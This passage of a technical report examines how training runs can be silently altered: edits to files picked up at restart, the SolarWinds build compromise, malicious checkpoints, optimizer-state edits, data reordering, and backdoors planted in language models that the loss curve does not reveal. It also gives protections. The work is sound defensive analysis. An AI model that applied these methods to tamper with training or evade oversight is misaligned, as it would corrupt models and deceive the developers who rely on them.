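- **Day 12.** A node fails. The platform substitutes a spare one, and about 11 minutes later it starts every process again. The ranks import the edited library and load a checkpoint that is at most about two hours old.
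- **Day 13.** The engineer notices the edit and reverses it. The job still has the edited function in memory.
- **Day 15.** Another node fails, and the restarted job imports the original library.

For about three days, the job ran a combination of files that no commit contains. The platform's record was accurate at launch but became inaccurate on day 12, although nobody changed the record or the repository. On day 16, comparing the shared directory with commit A would show no difference, but the weights would still reflect three days of training with the edited function.

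Some evidence of an edit would remain. The scheduler's log would show when each session began, and snapshots or access logs on the storage server could show what the file contained at the time. A large enough change might also bend the loss curve at the restart. Investigators would have to combine these sources, and the snapshots may have expired by the time anyone looks. Hashing the code at every process start, not only at submission, would show directly whether it had changed.

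An attacker can use the same sequence for sabotage, because a restarted job loads a malicious edit just as it loads the engineer's forgotten one. Editing a shared software installation can affect many jobs at once. An intern at ByteDance allegedly altered PyTorch files that colleagues' jobs used.

### The SolarWinds build

Attackers had exploited a similar gap between repository and product at SolarWinds, whose Orion software many organisations used to monitor their networks. *SUNSPOT*, a January 2021 analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate, explains how the attackers did it. The compromise had become public in December 2020.

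The attackers installed a program, which CrowdStrike named SUNSPOT, on a build server. Every second, it looked for running copies of MsBuild.exe, Microsoft's tool for managing compilation. When it found one, it read the command line from that process's memory to see whether the server was building Orion. To read that memory, SUNSPOT had given itself Windows's debugging privilege, which is roughly equivalent to the Linux permission to trace other processes.

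If the build was Orion, SUNSPOT backed up one source file and replaced it with a version containing a backdoor before the compiler read it. When the build tool exited, SUNSPOT restored the original. The compiler correctly compiled the file it found, so the finished product contained the backdoor. Developers who inspected the source directory afterwards would have seen their own code.

The attackers took care not to break the build, since an error would have led developers to investigate. SUNSPOT replaced the file only if its hash matched the version they had written the backdoor for. The inserted code also suppressed compiler warnings that might have drawn attention.

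CrowdStrike didn't name a culprit. MITRE ATT&CK's *SUNSPOT* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, attributes the malware's use to APT29, a group that the US government links to Russian foreign intelligence. The entry dates that use to at least February 2020, so the attack went undisclosed for about ten months.

A hash check of the source before or after the build wouldn't have exposed SUNSPOT, because the file needed to be checked when the compiler read it. Investigators found the program file, scheduled task and encrypted log that SUNSPOT had left on the build server. On a training cluster, similar evidence might be in a container that the platform destroys at the next restart.

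The damage lasts longer in training than in a software build because the altered weights carry over from one restart to the next. SUNSPOT had to repeat the swap for every build, since each build started from the restored source.

### Checkpoints that carry code

Anyone who can write to the checkpoint directory can alter the weights or other numbers that the job will load at its next restart. In some formats, a checkpoint can also make the job run code.

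PyTorch's standard save function stores the raw numbers alongside a description in pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file consists of instructions that the loader follows to rebuild the saved objects. To support almost any type of object, pickle allows instructions that import a function and call it with given arguments. A malicious file can therefore run commands under the account of whoever loads it. In a training job, every rank that opened the file would run them.

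When PyTorch's `weights_only` option is on, the loader accepts only a short list of approved types and functions, enough for ordinary arrays, numbers and dictionaries, and rejects files that contain anything else. PyTorch made this the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Programs that save other kinds of object can approve more types or return to unrestricted loading. Unrestricted loading brings back the original risk, and old training code may well use it to keep old checkpoints readable.

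OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (27 January 2026) describes two checks missing from the restricted loader. The loader didn't check that an object was a dictionary before applying an instruction to add dictionary entries to it, or that an array contained as much data as the file declared. An attacker could use a crafted checkpoint to exploit these gaps, corrupt the process's memory and potentially execute code, even with `weights_only` turned on. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. The advisory lists all earlier versions as affected and rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

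The advisory gives stronger evidence of memory corruption than of a working attack. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the official record of the flaw, includes a 30 January assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA listed no known exploitation and judged that an attack would be hard to automate, but it rated the possible technical impact as "total". `weights_only` still blocks the easy attack, in which a file names a function for the loader to run, but it doesn't make an untrusted file safe to open, because the loader must still interpret a complicated format correctly.

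Fixes also reach training clusters slowly. In mid-2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still listed the PyTorch packages in its bookworm and trixie releases as vulnerable. Teams often keep one software version throughout a long run to avoid surprises. Solar Open used a test build of PyTorch 2.9.0 from August 2025, which predates the fix. A team using such a build in early 2026 would have had to choose between changing the framework mid-run and continuing with a known flaw.

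The risk from code hidden in a checkpoint depends on who can write checkpoints and who loads them. A researcher who already controls the job's code gains little by hiding more code in its checkpoint. The risk is greater when the two groups differ, for instance when a colleague can write to the shared folder but can't log in to the nodes, or when an evaluation service with wider access loads checkpoints from many teams. In these cases, a format that contains only arrays and a simple header, such as safetensors, is better because loading it never calls functions named in the file. An integrity check is still needed to detect changed weights, which would load normally in any format.

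### What would block an edit

The right protection depends on when the job reads the file and who needs to write to it.

| Moment of reading | Whose write access matters | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Late import | Anyone who can write to a directory on the import path | Code in a read-only image |
| New data-loader worker | The same people, if the worker imports from disk | Read-only image, or fork |
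| Configuration polling | Anyone who can write to the control file | Narrow permissions and a log of values |
| Compiled-kernel cache | Anyone who can write to the cache directory | A separate cache for each job, with hashes of the compiled files |
| Restart: packages and code | Whoever maintains the shared installation or package archive | Fixed versions, with hashes checked at each start |
| Restart: checkpoint | The job's account and anyone else with access to the folder | Hashes recorded at saving, and storage that prevents overwriting |

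A read-only image works well for code because a training program rarely needs to modify itself. The platform builds the image once, identifies it by a hash of its contents, and gives every restart the same one. But this protects only what is in the image. If the launch command adds a shared directory to the import path, the job can still run whatever code that directory contains. This setup is convenient for researchers who change their code daily. Someone with root on the node may also be able to alter the image's files on its disk.

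ByteDance's image loader starts a container before the whole image has arrived and fetches the remaining blocks in the background, from a cluster cache or from other nodes. A hash of the complete image can't protect blocks that arrive later unless each node checks every block as it comes in.

Content hashes are more flexible because files can stay on shared storage. The platform records a hash of each file at launch and checks the file against it at every restart. A tenant who can edit the code could also edit a check inside the training program, so the check has to run outside the tenant's control. It must also be impossible to change the file between the check and the read, as SUNSPOT illustrates. Copying the files to a read-only location and checking the copy before the job uses it prevents such changes.

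Hashing a large checkpoint adds little overhead. Solar Open's checkpoints came to about 1.3 TB, but each node wrote only around 20 GB of that on average. At one gigabyte per second, a node could hash its share in about 20 seconds. It would do this roughly every two hours, and training could continue meanwhile. Checking the hash would reveal whether the checkpoint had changed since the job saved it, but not whether someone had already tampered with the job's memory.

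A lighter measure is to copy the code at submission. PyPI's *SnapBATCH* page describes a replacement for Slurm's submission command that commits the current changes to a new branch, copies the branch to a separate directory and runs the job from there. Later edits to the researcher's working directory then don't affect the job, and the repository keeps a record of the code that the job started with. The tool includes uncommitted changes to tracked files, but the only untracked files it includes are Python and shell scripts, so it can miss a new configuration file. It also doesn't cover libraries outside the directory. By default, the copy sits in the user's home directory, where the user can still edit it, so the tool protects well against accidental changes but poorly against deliberate tampering.

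Shared storage often uses NFS, a protocol that gives many machines access to one server's files. Linux NFS servers normally apply "root squash", which treats requests from a node's root account as if they came from an account with almost no privileges. This stops root on a compute node from directly overwriting other people's protected files. But in its common configuration, NFS accepts the user number that the node sends, and root on the node can act as any user, so root squash alone can't protect a researcher's code from a colleague with root. Requiring users to authenticate with Kerberos, a network login system, makes impersonation harder, although root may still be able to take the credentials of someone logged in to the same node.

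Code is better protected if the storage server refuses all writes from compute nodes, whatever account they come from. Engineers would publish new versions through a separate machine that requires review. Someone with root on a compute node could then change only what that node's own processes see. Checkpoints need a different rule, because the job has to save them from those same nodes. The server can let the job create new checkpoint files but block anyone on the nodes from altering or deleting existing ones until a set period has passed.

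## Changing the optimizer's state and settings

Someone who can write to a training process's memory or checkpoints can change the numbers the optimizer uses to turn gradients into weight updates, without changing the code. They might change a single setting or an array with an entry for every weight. The optimizer's formula determines how quickly most of these changes fade, so a defender can calculate fairly exactly how long they last.

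### Adam's update

Most language-model training uses some version of Adam, the optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). The usual version today is AdamW, from Loshchilov and Hutter's *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as the default in many frameworks. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, write out its update for a weight θ with gradient g at step t:

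mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η( m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λθₜ )

The first moment, m, and the second moment, v, are the optimizer's running averages of gradients and of squared gradients. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set the fraction of each old average to keep at each step. β₁ is usually 0.9. β₂ is 0.999 by default, but many language-model runs use 0.95. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in the run. The corrected values m̂ and v̂ compensate for this, and the correction fades as t grows. The learning rate, η, scales the whole update, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

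The weight decay, λ, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter applied this pull separately, so that it isn't divided by √v̂. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical value for language models, while Altenbernd and colleagues used 0.01.

If a weight's gradient stays steady at g, m approaches g and √v approaches |g|. Their ratio is then about 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η per step however large g is. Editing η therefore changes the step size directly, while multiplying every gradient by the same number makes almost no difference in the long run.

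The values are stored as follows.

| Value | While the job runs | In a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Weights θ | GPU memory | Yes |
| Moments m and v | GPU memory, or host memory if the job moves them there | Yes, each with one number per weight |
| Step counter t | A small number stored with the moments | Yes |
| η, β₁, β₂, ε and λ | Ordinary Python objects in host memory | Usually, with the optimizer's state |
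| Gradient g | GPU memory, for about one step | No |

In PyTorch, the optimizer's saved state includes its settings, and loading that state restores them. If somebody changes β₂ in memory, the new value can pass into the next checkpoint and return after a restart, even though the launch configuration still has the original value. Many programs, however, recalculate the learning rate from a schedule at every step, so a manual change to it disappears at the next step unless the schedule changes too. Engineers also lower the learning rate mid-run for good reasons, as Meta's team did in *OPT* (2022) when the loss diverged.

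### How long a change lasts

Suppose that the gradients are steady and somebody multiplies v by 100, once. The update divides by the square root of v, so the step falls to a tenth of its normal size. Each later step then replaces a fraction 1 − β₂ of the inflated average with a normal value. After k steps, v is 1 + 99β₂ᵏ times normal, and the step, as a fraction of its normal size, is

1 / √(1 + 99β₂ᵏ).

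| Steps since the change | Step size, β₂ = 0.999 | Step size, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 11% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 41% | 100% |
| 6,000 | 90% | 100% |

With β₂ = 0.999, each update is still only about a sixth of its normal size after 1,000 steps. Over the whole recovery, the lost movement in the weights equals about 3,400 normal steps, compared with about 66 when β₂ is 0.95. At 20 seconds a step, the pace on Meta's cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 3,400 steps take about 19 hours.

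Dividing v by 100 has the opposite effect. With β₂ = 0.999, the next step is about 9.5 times too large. Recovery is quicker because normal gradients soon outweigh the shrunken average, and after 1,000 steps the step size is about 25 per cent above normal. By then the oversized steps may have done considerable damage, which the loss would probably show. Steps that are too small are harder to notice. They can even lower the loss for a while, as a planned reduction in the learning rate often does.

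Real gradients are noisy, so these figures are only a guide, but training runs show the same persistence. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes image classifiers whose gradients spiked early in training. The gradients fell within a few steps, but v stayed large for much longer. The resulting small updates kept the models from escaping a region of high loss.

A change to m fades faster than a change to v. With β₁ = 0.9, about half a per cent of a change to m remains after 50 steps. With β₂ = 0.999, about 82 per cent of what a spike adds to v remains after 200 steps. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated a single outsized gradient in *SPAM* and found that m took about 50 steps to recover, while v still hadn't recovered when the simulation ended at 200 steps.

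Editing only part of the state can also cause problems, because the formula works correctly only when the moments and the step counter match. If somebody sets m and v to zero late in a run but leaves t alone, the optimizer doesn't correct for the averages restarting from zero. With steady gradients and β₂ = 0.999, the steps grow to more than six times normal within a dozen steps. Resetting t but keeping the moments cuts the next step to about a third of normal, or more than doubles it if β₂ is 0.95. An engineer who restores an incomplete checkpoint could accidentally cause either mismatch. Huang and colleagues' optimizer resets both moments on purpose, and after each reset it raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps to keep training stable.

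The optimizer's state recovers after a change, but nothing similar restores the weights. Steps that were too small or too large left the run with different weights, and every later gradient depends on the current weights, so the run continues along a different path even after m and v return to normal. Weight decay slowly shrinks weight differences that no gradient opposes or reinforces, but with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.1, halving such a difference takes about 35,000 steps. By comparison, a change to m halves in about seven steps, and a change to v halves in 14 or 693, depending on β₂.

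A changed setting stays in place until somebody changes it back or a restart replaces it, but its effects can build up slowly. At the same learning rate, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by about 18 per cent over 10,000 steps. Raising the weight decay to 1 would shrink it by about 86 per cent, although no single step would look unusual.

### Altering one rank of many

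In a job with N copies of the model, the ranks average their gradients before each update. If one of them multiplies its gradient by c and the ranks otherwise agree, the average becomes

(N − 1 + c) / N

times its normal value. N is the number of copies and can be much smaller than the number of GPUs. If each copy fills 128 GPUs, for instance, a job on 16,384 GPUs has 128 copies. Multiplying one copy's gradient by 10 then raises the average by about 7 per cent, and doubling the average takes a factor of 129.

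Even doubling the average gradient has a limited effect on Adam, because if the doubling continues, m and √v both double and the step returns to normal. A change in the gradient's direction doesn't cancel out like this. In practice, the ranks process different examples and their gradients point in different directions, so a rank with an outsized gradient pulls the average towards its own examples.

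Most large jobs also use gradient clipping, which shortens the averaged gradient if its length, or norm, exceeds a limit. This prevents one rank from causing an enormous step, but it preserves the average's direction, so it shrinks the other ranks' contributions along with the outsized one.

Altenbernd and colleagues point out that clipping also fails when an overflow makes the norm infinite, because the formula then multiplies the gradient by zero. One rank with a large enough gradient could therefore make the job discard every rank's work for that step, and the optimizer would move the weights using only the old momentum in m. Their experiments used a single GPU, so the effect on larger jobs is an inference from the formula, though a straightforward one.

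If someone changes the weights on one copy, all copies still apply the same averaged update, so the altered copy moves in parallel with the others and the gap between them closes only at the slow pace of weight decay. The altered copy also calculates its gradients from the wrong weights, and these gradients go into the average that all copies use. If someone changes the learning rate or v on one copy, that copy takes steps of a different size and drifts further from the others with every update. Comparing copies can reveal both kinds of change.

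A restart can remove the difference between copies or spread it. When every rank holds a full copy, usually only one rank writes the checkpoint, and all of them load it after a failure. The restart therefore spreads a change made on that rank to the whole job and removes a change made on any other, though it doesn't undo the effect that the changed copy's gradients have already had on the shared weights. In systems that divide the optimizer's work among ranks, an altered slice reaches every copy even without a restart, so the copies don't differ.

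### What hardware faults do to training

Few researchers have edited a large training run by hand to see what happens. The closest substitute is research on silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta attributed six interruptions of its 54-day Llama 3 run to such faults, and Google estimated that they affected Gemini training every week or two.

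In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on real faulty machines. They obtained 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy node. Both nodes in a pair trained the same model from the same starting point. The compiler made all healthy nodes produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

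The errors in the gradients were small. When Ma and colleagues corrected the faulty node's weights after every step, so that errors couldn't accumulate, the worst node's gradient differed from the true one by at most 5.1 per cent of its length. They then let the errors accumulate while pretraining a model with 32 layers. The faulty and healthy nodes had nearly identical training losses, but their weights moved steadily further apart.

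One node worked correctly until around step 450 and then quickly diverged from the healthy run. Most nodes diverged at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that an error pushes the run onto a different path and the shape of the loss surface then drives the divergence. If so, the size of a brief manual change may be a poor guide to how different the final weights will be.

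Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse. In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on six question-answering tasks. Most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. Training on a healthy node with the data in a different order changed the answers at least as much as these faults did. But on one task, one faulty node's loss spiked near the end of training, and the resulting model got every test question wrong, while the healthy node's model got 91 per cent right.

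These experiments used one node at a time, so no healthy machines diluted the errors. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) used 16 GPUs and simulated a persistent defect in one. They based the errors on detailed simulations of the chip's circuits and completed 7,664 training runs of two small models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 per cent of the runs ended within 1 per cent of the fault-free run's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

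Some runs were much worse than the average. In one number format, with an error at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but one run in twenty reached 192 or more. Errors that began earlier in training did more damage. Tyagi and colleagues also identified a pattern they call gradual drift, in which the loss looks normal while the weights move away from those of the fault-free run. Models with this pattern scored lower on two language tests even though their perplexity was close to normal.

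Errors in the weight gradients did little harm in these runs. Tyagi and colleagues credit momentum, which smooths out errors, and averaging, which reduced one GPU's error to a sixteenth. Errors earlier in the calculation did more harm. Averaging alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because when GPUs share only gradients, those earlier errors are also averaged before they reach the other GPUs. They may grow as they pass through the rest of the calculation.

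Altenbernd and colleagues measured how much training progress was lost when they flipped bits during matrix multiplications on a single GPU. They trained models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Bursts of one to five faulty steps, about once every 100 steps, raised the smallest model's final loss from 3.50 to 3.61. Across the models, runs with faults were about 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind fault-free ones after 10,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per burst. The researchers chose the most damaging faults and a rate far above that of real hardware, so these totals don't predict how much progress an ordinary run would lose.

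In another of their runs, which had no gradient clipping, one corrupted gradient made v infinite. The optimizer then divided by infinity, so the updates fell to zero and training stopped making progress while the job kept running. Unlike the hundredfold increase in the earlier example, an infinite v never decays, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite.

Errors that barely disturb the loss at first may matter most later. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small language models during 1 per cent of training steps. Errors in several parts caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the values a model uses to decide which earlier words to attend to, barely moved the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end, so an engineer who watched only for spikes would have missed them.

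### From accidents to deliberate changes

Hardware faults are an imperfect model for manual changes. Ma and colleagues studied nodes that made calculation errors, and Xia and colleagues deliberately left weights and optimizer state untouched. A person with a debugger or a checkpoint can alter those stored values, and the change stays in the run. Tyagi and colleagues compare their study with four earlier ones, of which only Yu and colleagues' put faults into the optimizer's state.

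Faults are also untargeted, so random errors in millions of gradients mostly point in unrelated directions, and later training can correct for many of them. An engineer's mistake is usually more systematic, since a wrong learning rate affects every weight at every step. A saboteur can go further and choose a change for its effect on the model. The fault studies show that small, unplanned errors can alter the course of training without an obvious change in the loss, but they can't put an upper limit on the harm a planned change could do.

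*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using a model whose layers are spread over several participants. One participant is malicious and can alter only a quarter of the layers. It tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. With the trigger, the finished model answered 94 per cent of unsafe requests. Its validation loss, measured on data held back from training, was almost the same as in a clean run. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60 per cent of the requests.

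That experiment fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model, and the attacker knew in advance which layers it would control, so the result doesn't establish that the same attack would work in a large pretraining run. But the attack resembles what somebody with write access to one node's weights might attempt much more closely than a hardware fault does, and it barely showed in the loss.

### Why a normal loss curve is weak evidence

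The loss curve, the obvious check on whether a run went as planned, can miss a backdoor because it averages over ordinary examples, and a backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that a model with a backdoor can have low error on both its training data and clean test data.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) by altering only the code that computes the loss. An image classifier trained with the altered code had the same accuracy on ordinary images, 65.3 per cent, as one trained with the original code. On images with the trigger, the backdoored classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer 99 per cent of the time. A text classifier's accuracy on ordinary text fell only from 91.4 to 91.3 per cent.

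Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted that a reviewer could find such a change by reading the code. The tests in the popular repositories they examined checked only the shape of the loss output, not its value. But reading the repository wouldn't reveal a loss function replaced only in a running process.

*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) showed that altering the loss code and model structure can make models reveal whose data they were trained on. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that altered model code can add to the gradients without directly changing the reported loss. The loss curve is therefore reliable only if the process that writes it has not been tampered with, and a person who can attach a debugger to that process can change the values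 it writes.

Larger models may make the average loss even less informative about backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The number of malicious documents needed for a backdoor stayed roughly constant, so their share of the data, and therefore their weight in the average loss, fell by a factor of about 40 from the smallest dataset to the largest.

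*PoTS* (2025) describes methods of checking a training run that look for large jumps in the loss between checkpoints. These could catch a crude change, such as a learning rate a hundred times too high or an optimizer that has stopped updating the weights. But jumps can also happen without tampering. Huang and colleagues found frequent small bumps in the loss of ordinary runs, with gradients up to 1,000 times larger than usual.

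## Changing the data order and random seeds

Two runs with the same starting weights, code, settings, and training examples can still produce different models if the examples arrive in a different order. A person with a shell can change that order without touching the dataset by editing the few values, stored in memory or in a checkpoint, that determine which examples the job reads next.

### How a job picks its next batch

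Most training programs shuffle their data with a random-number generator that starts from a chosen number called the seed. The same seed and shuffling code always give the same order, so a job can rebuild the order after a crash without having stored it.

Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large language models, keeps the order of the training data in three lookup tables. It builds them from the documents, the number of samples, the length of each sample and the random seed, according to NVIDIA's *datasets package*. In an early version of the code, hosted by ORNL, a US national laboratory, the document index puts the documents in order, the sample index gives the document and offset where each sample begins, and the shuffle index maps each sample number to a random entry in the sample index. To fetch sample 5,000, the job looks up entry 5,000 in the shuffle index, uses it to find where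 the sample begins in the sample index, and reads the tokens from there.

When a run combines several datasets, mixture weights set the share each contributes. The sampler tracks the run's position in the data, and the job divides each batch among the ranks. Checkpoints save only some of these values.

| Value | In a checkpoint? | At a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Seed and mixture weights | Often, with the configuration | The job usually reads them from its launch settings again |
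| Lookup tables | Usually not | The job rebuilds them from the seed or loads them from a cache file |
| Position in the data | Yes, if the program saves it | The sampler skips ahead to it, or starts from zero if it is missing |
| Division among ranks | Usually not | The job works it out from the current number of ranks |
| Random state of data-loader workers | Only if the program defines how to save it | The workers restore it or begin a new random sequence |

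By default, PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader* saves the number of batches it has delivered and moves the sampler forward by that number after a restart. The loader in the Kempner Institute's *Stateful dataloader* page also saves the sampler's state and the epoch (the current pass through the data). NVIDIA's *megatron datasets* page warns developers that a run will start again at the first sample if the program doesn't save its position.

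Editing a job's saved position in its training data can make it skip or repeat examples. MaxText, Google's training software, has a launch setting for the starting position because engineers need it to resume runs. Changing the seed at a restart reshuffles the data, so the old position no longer separates used examples from unused ones. Megatron's early code, also in ORNL's copy, names the cache file after the dataset's path, and later launches load the file if it exists. Anyone who can write to this file can also rearrange the data, while the dataset and seed still match the job's records.

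Changing the seed in a running process normally doesn't affect a data order the job has already computed. Changing that order mid-run would require altering the lookup tables or the sampler's counter, and the change would take effect only after the job had used the batches already in its queue. A change on one rank would affect only that rank's share of each batch, but the resulting gradients would still be averaged with those from the other ranks.

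Seeds also determine the model's initial weights, which the program sets only at the first launch, and any random noise it adds during training. The ByteDance intern allegedly replaced random seeds in colleagues' jobs.

### Why order changes the weights

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the simplest form of the training step: it multiplies each batch's gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The two training examples have these losses:

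A: ½(w − 1)², with gradient w − 1

B: 2(w − 3)², with gradient 4(w − 3)

If A comes first, its gradient is −1 and the weight w rises to 0.1. B's gradient is then −11.6, so w ends at 1.26. If B comes first, its gradient is −12 and w rises to 1.2. A's gradient is then 0.2, which lowers w to 1.18. The model trains on each example once in both orders, but A raises w when it comes first and lowers it when it comes second.

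Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the result of N such steps as

θ_N+1 = θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σ_k<j Hⱼ g_k + …

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights θ₁, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum pairs each batch with those before it, so it depends on the order. In the example, the first part gives 1.3 either way, and the second subtracts 0.04 or 0.12.

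The order-dependent part shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate in the example cuts the gap between the two results from 0.08 to 0.02. This formula leaves out other sources of order dependence in real runs. The learning rate usually changes during the run, so an example's position affects how far it can move the weights, and Adam's running averages give more weight to recent batches. These effects mostly act as noise when the order is random, but an attacker tries to choose an order in which they add up.

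### Attacks that use only genuine data

Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attack based on changing the data order could work. Their attacker controls part of the data pipeline, such as the storage manager or the code that fetches batches in advance, which a person with root on a training node could also do. A "white-box" attacker can calculate the model's loss on each example. A "black-box" attacker, who has no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data, watches the data pass during the first epoch, trains a small substitute model on it, and ranks the examples by the substitute's losses.

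The attack has three variants. Reordering changes the sequence of batches but keeps their contents. Reshuffling moves individual examples between batches. Replacement lets the attacker repeat some examples and leave others out. Shumailov and colleagues tested reordering and reshuffling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes, and on AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The table shows test accuracy under the most damaging of four ranking rules, with 32 examples per batch.

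| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordered batches | 78.2% | 51.5% | 90.4% |
| Reshuffled examples | 26.1% | 18.0% | 56.5% |

These figures come from each run's best epoch. For reshuffling, that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only observing. Accuracy on the image datasets then fell to roughly the level of guessing. Reordering was harder to notice. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 78.2 per cent on test images scored 99.6 per cent on its training images, so an engineer who looked only at training results would have thought it was training normally.

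Having the program form new batches in every epoch was a simple remedy for reordering, which then lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100, close to the ordinary variation between runs. Even with this remedy, reshuffling lowered accuracy by at least 55 points on CIFAR-10.

A brief attack could also have lasting effects. In one test, the attacker interfered only in the tenth epoch, and the remaining epochs used random order. With one ranking rule, accuracy was still three points lower at epoch 100.

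Shumailov and colleagues used replacement to plant backdoors. They computed the gradient that images with a trigger would have produced, then searched the clean data for a batch with a similar gradient, so the model never saw the trigger during training. With a trigger that covered 30 per cent of the image, the white-box attack made the model give the attacker's chosen answer 91 per cent of the time, and the black-box attack up to 68 per cent. Altering the data directly achieved 99 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. But results varied widely with the chosen answer, and a second trigger, made of white lines, reached only 34 per cent even with the white-box attack.

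### Slower learning in single-pass training

The black-box attack collects data during the first epoch and reorders it in later epochs, so it doesn't transfer directly to pretraining that goes through its data only once. However, someone with a shell can often read the dataset on shared storage and rank its examples in advance.

Replacing one random data order with another seems to do little harm. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times, changing only the data order, and the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.007, slightly less than across runs that differed only in their initial weights. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, with a few outliers. One of the 410-million-parameter runs failed to learn properly,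 but each seed in the main set determined both the initial weights and the data order, so the failure can't be attributed to the order.

A deliberately sorted dataset is a harder test. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models on the same 300 billion tokens in random order and in orders sorted by three linguistic scores, such as word frequency. The scores correlated with how difficult each sample was for trained models, so these orders resembled the low-to-high ranking that ruined the CIFAR-10 models, but the language models still trained successfully. Some of the smaller models were more stable late in training with sorted data than with random order, and the differences had narrowed by 410 million parameters.

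This is good evidence that sorting alone doesn't ruin language-model pretraining, but it didn't test an attack. Elgaar and Amiri were trying to improve the models and fixed the order before training, whereas the 2021 attacker kept re-ranking examples during training.

Moving valuable data to the wrong part of a run can make training less efficient. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that varied when a fixed amount of mathematical text appeared in training. One model had 630 million parameters and trained on a total of about 221 billion tokens. When the learning rate fell throughout the final phase, mixing in the mathematics earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it for the end. When the learning rate was constant, saving it for the end gave the lower loss. A manual change to the learning rate can therefore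 turn a good data order into a poor one without any change to the data.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports earlier experiments that put the same high-quality data in a different tenth of each run. The final loss depended on which tenth, and the best position was predictable from AdamW's settings. This prediction helped improve a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. A saboteur could use the same prediction to find a bad position. Moving the data there would probably waste computation, since these studies report differences in loss, not failed runs.

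The newest attack that changes only the order is much smaller. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and placed them first. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04 per cent, compared with 95.93 per cent in normal training. They ran each condition once, and a 20-example version did more damage than a 50-example one, so part of the difference may be chance. Their method tries thousands of candidate examples for each position, almost 500,000 trial sequences in all, which would take an enormous amount of computation on a large language model.

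### Steering what a model learns

Average loss can hide changes in particular abilities. In Elgaar and Amiri's experiments, sorting the training data by word frequency lowered accuracy on one grammar test of superlatives such as "at most" by around 14 percentage points on average compared with random order. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on a test of questions by about nine points, though not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting also changed when the models trained on computer code, medical abstracts and web pages, so the type of text, rather than its difficulty, may have caused these effects.

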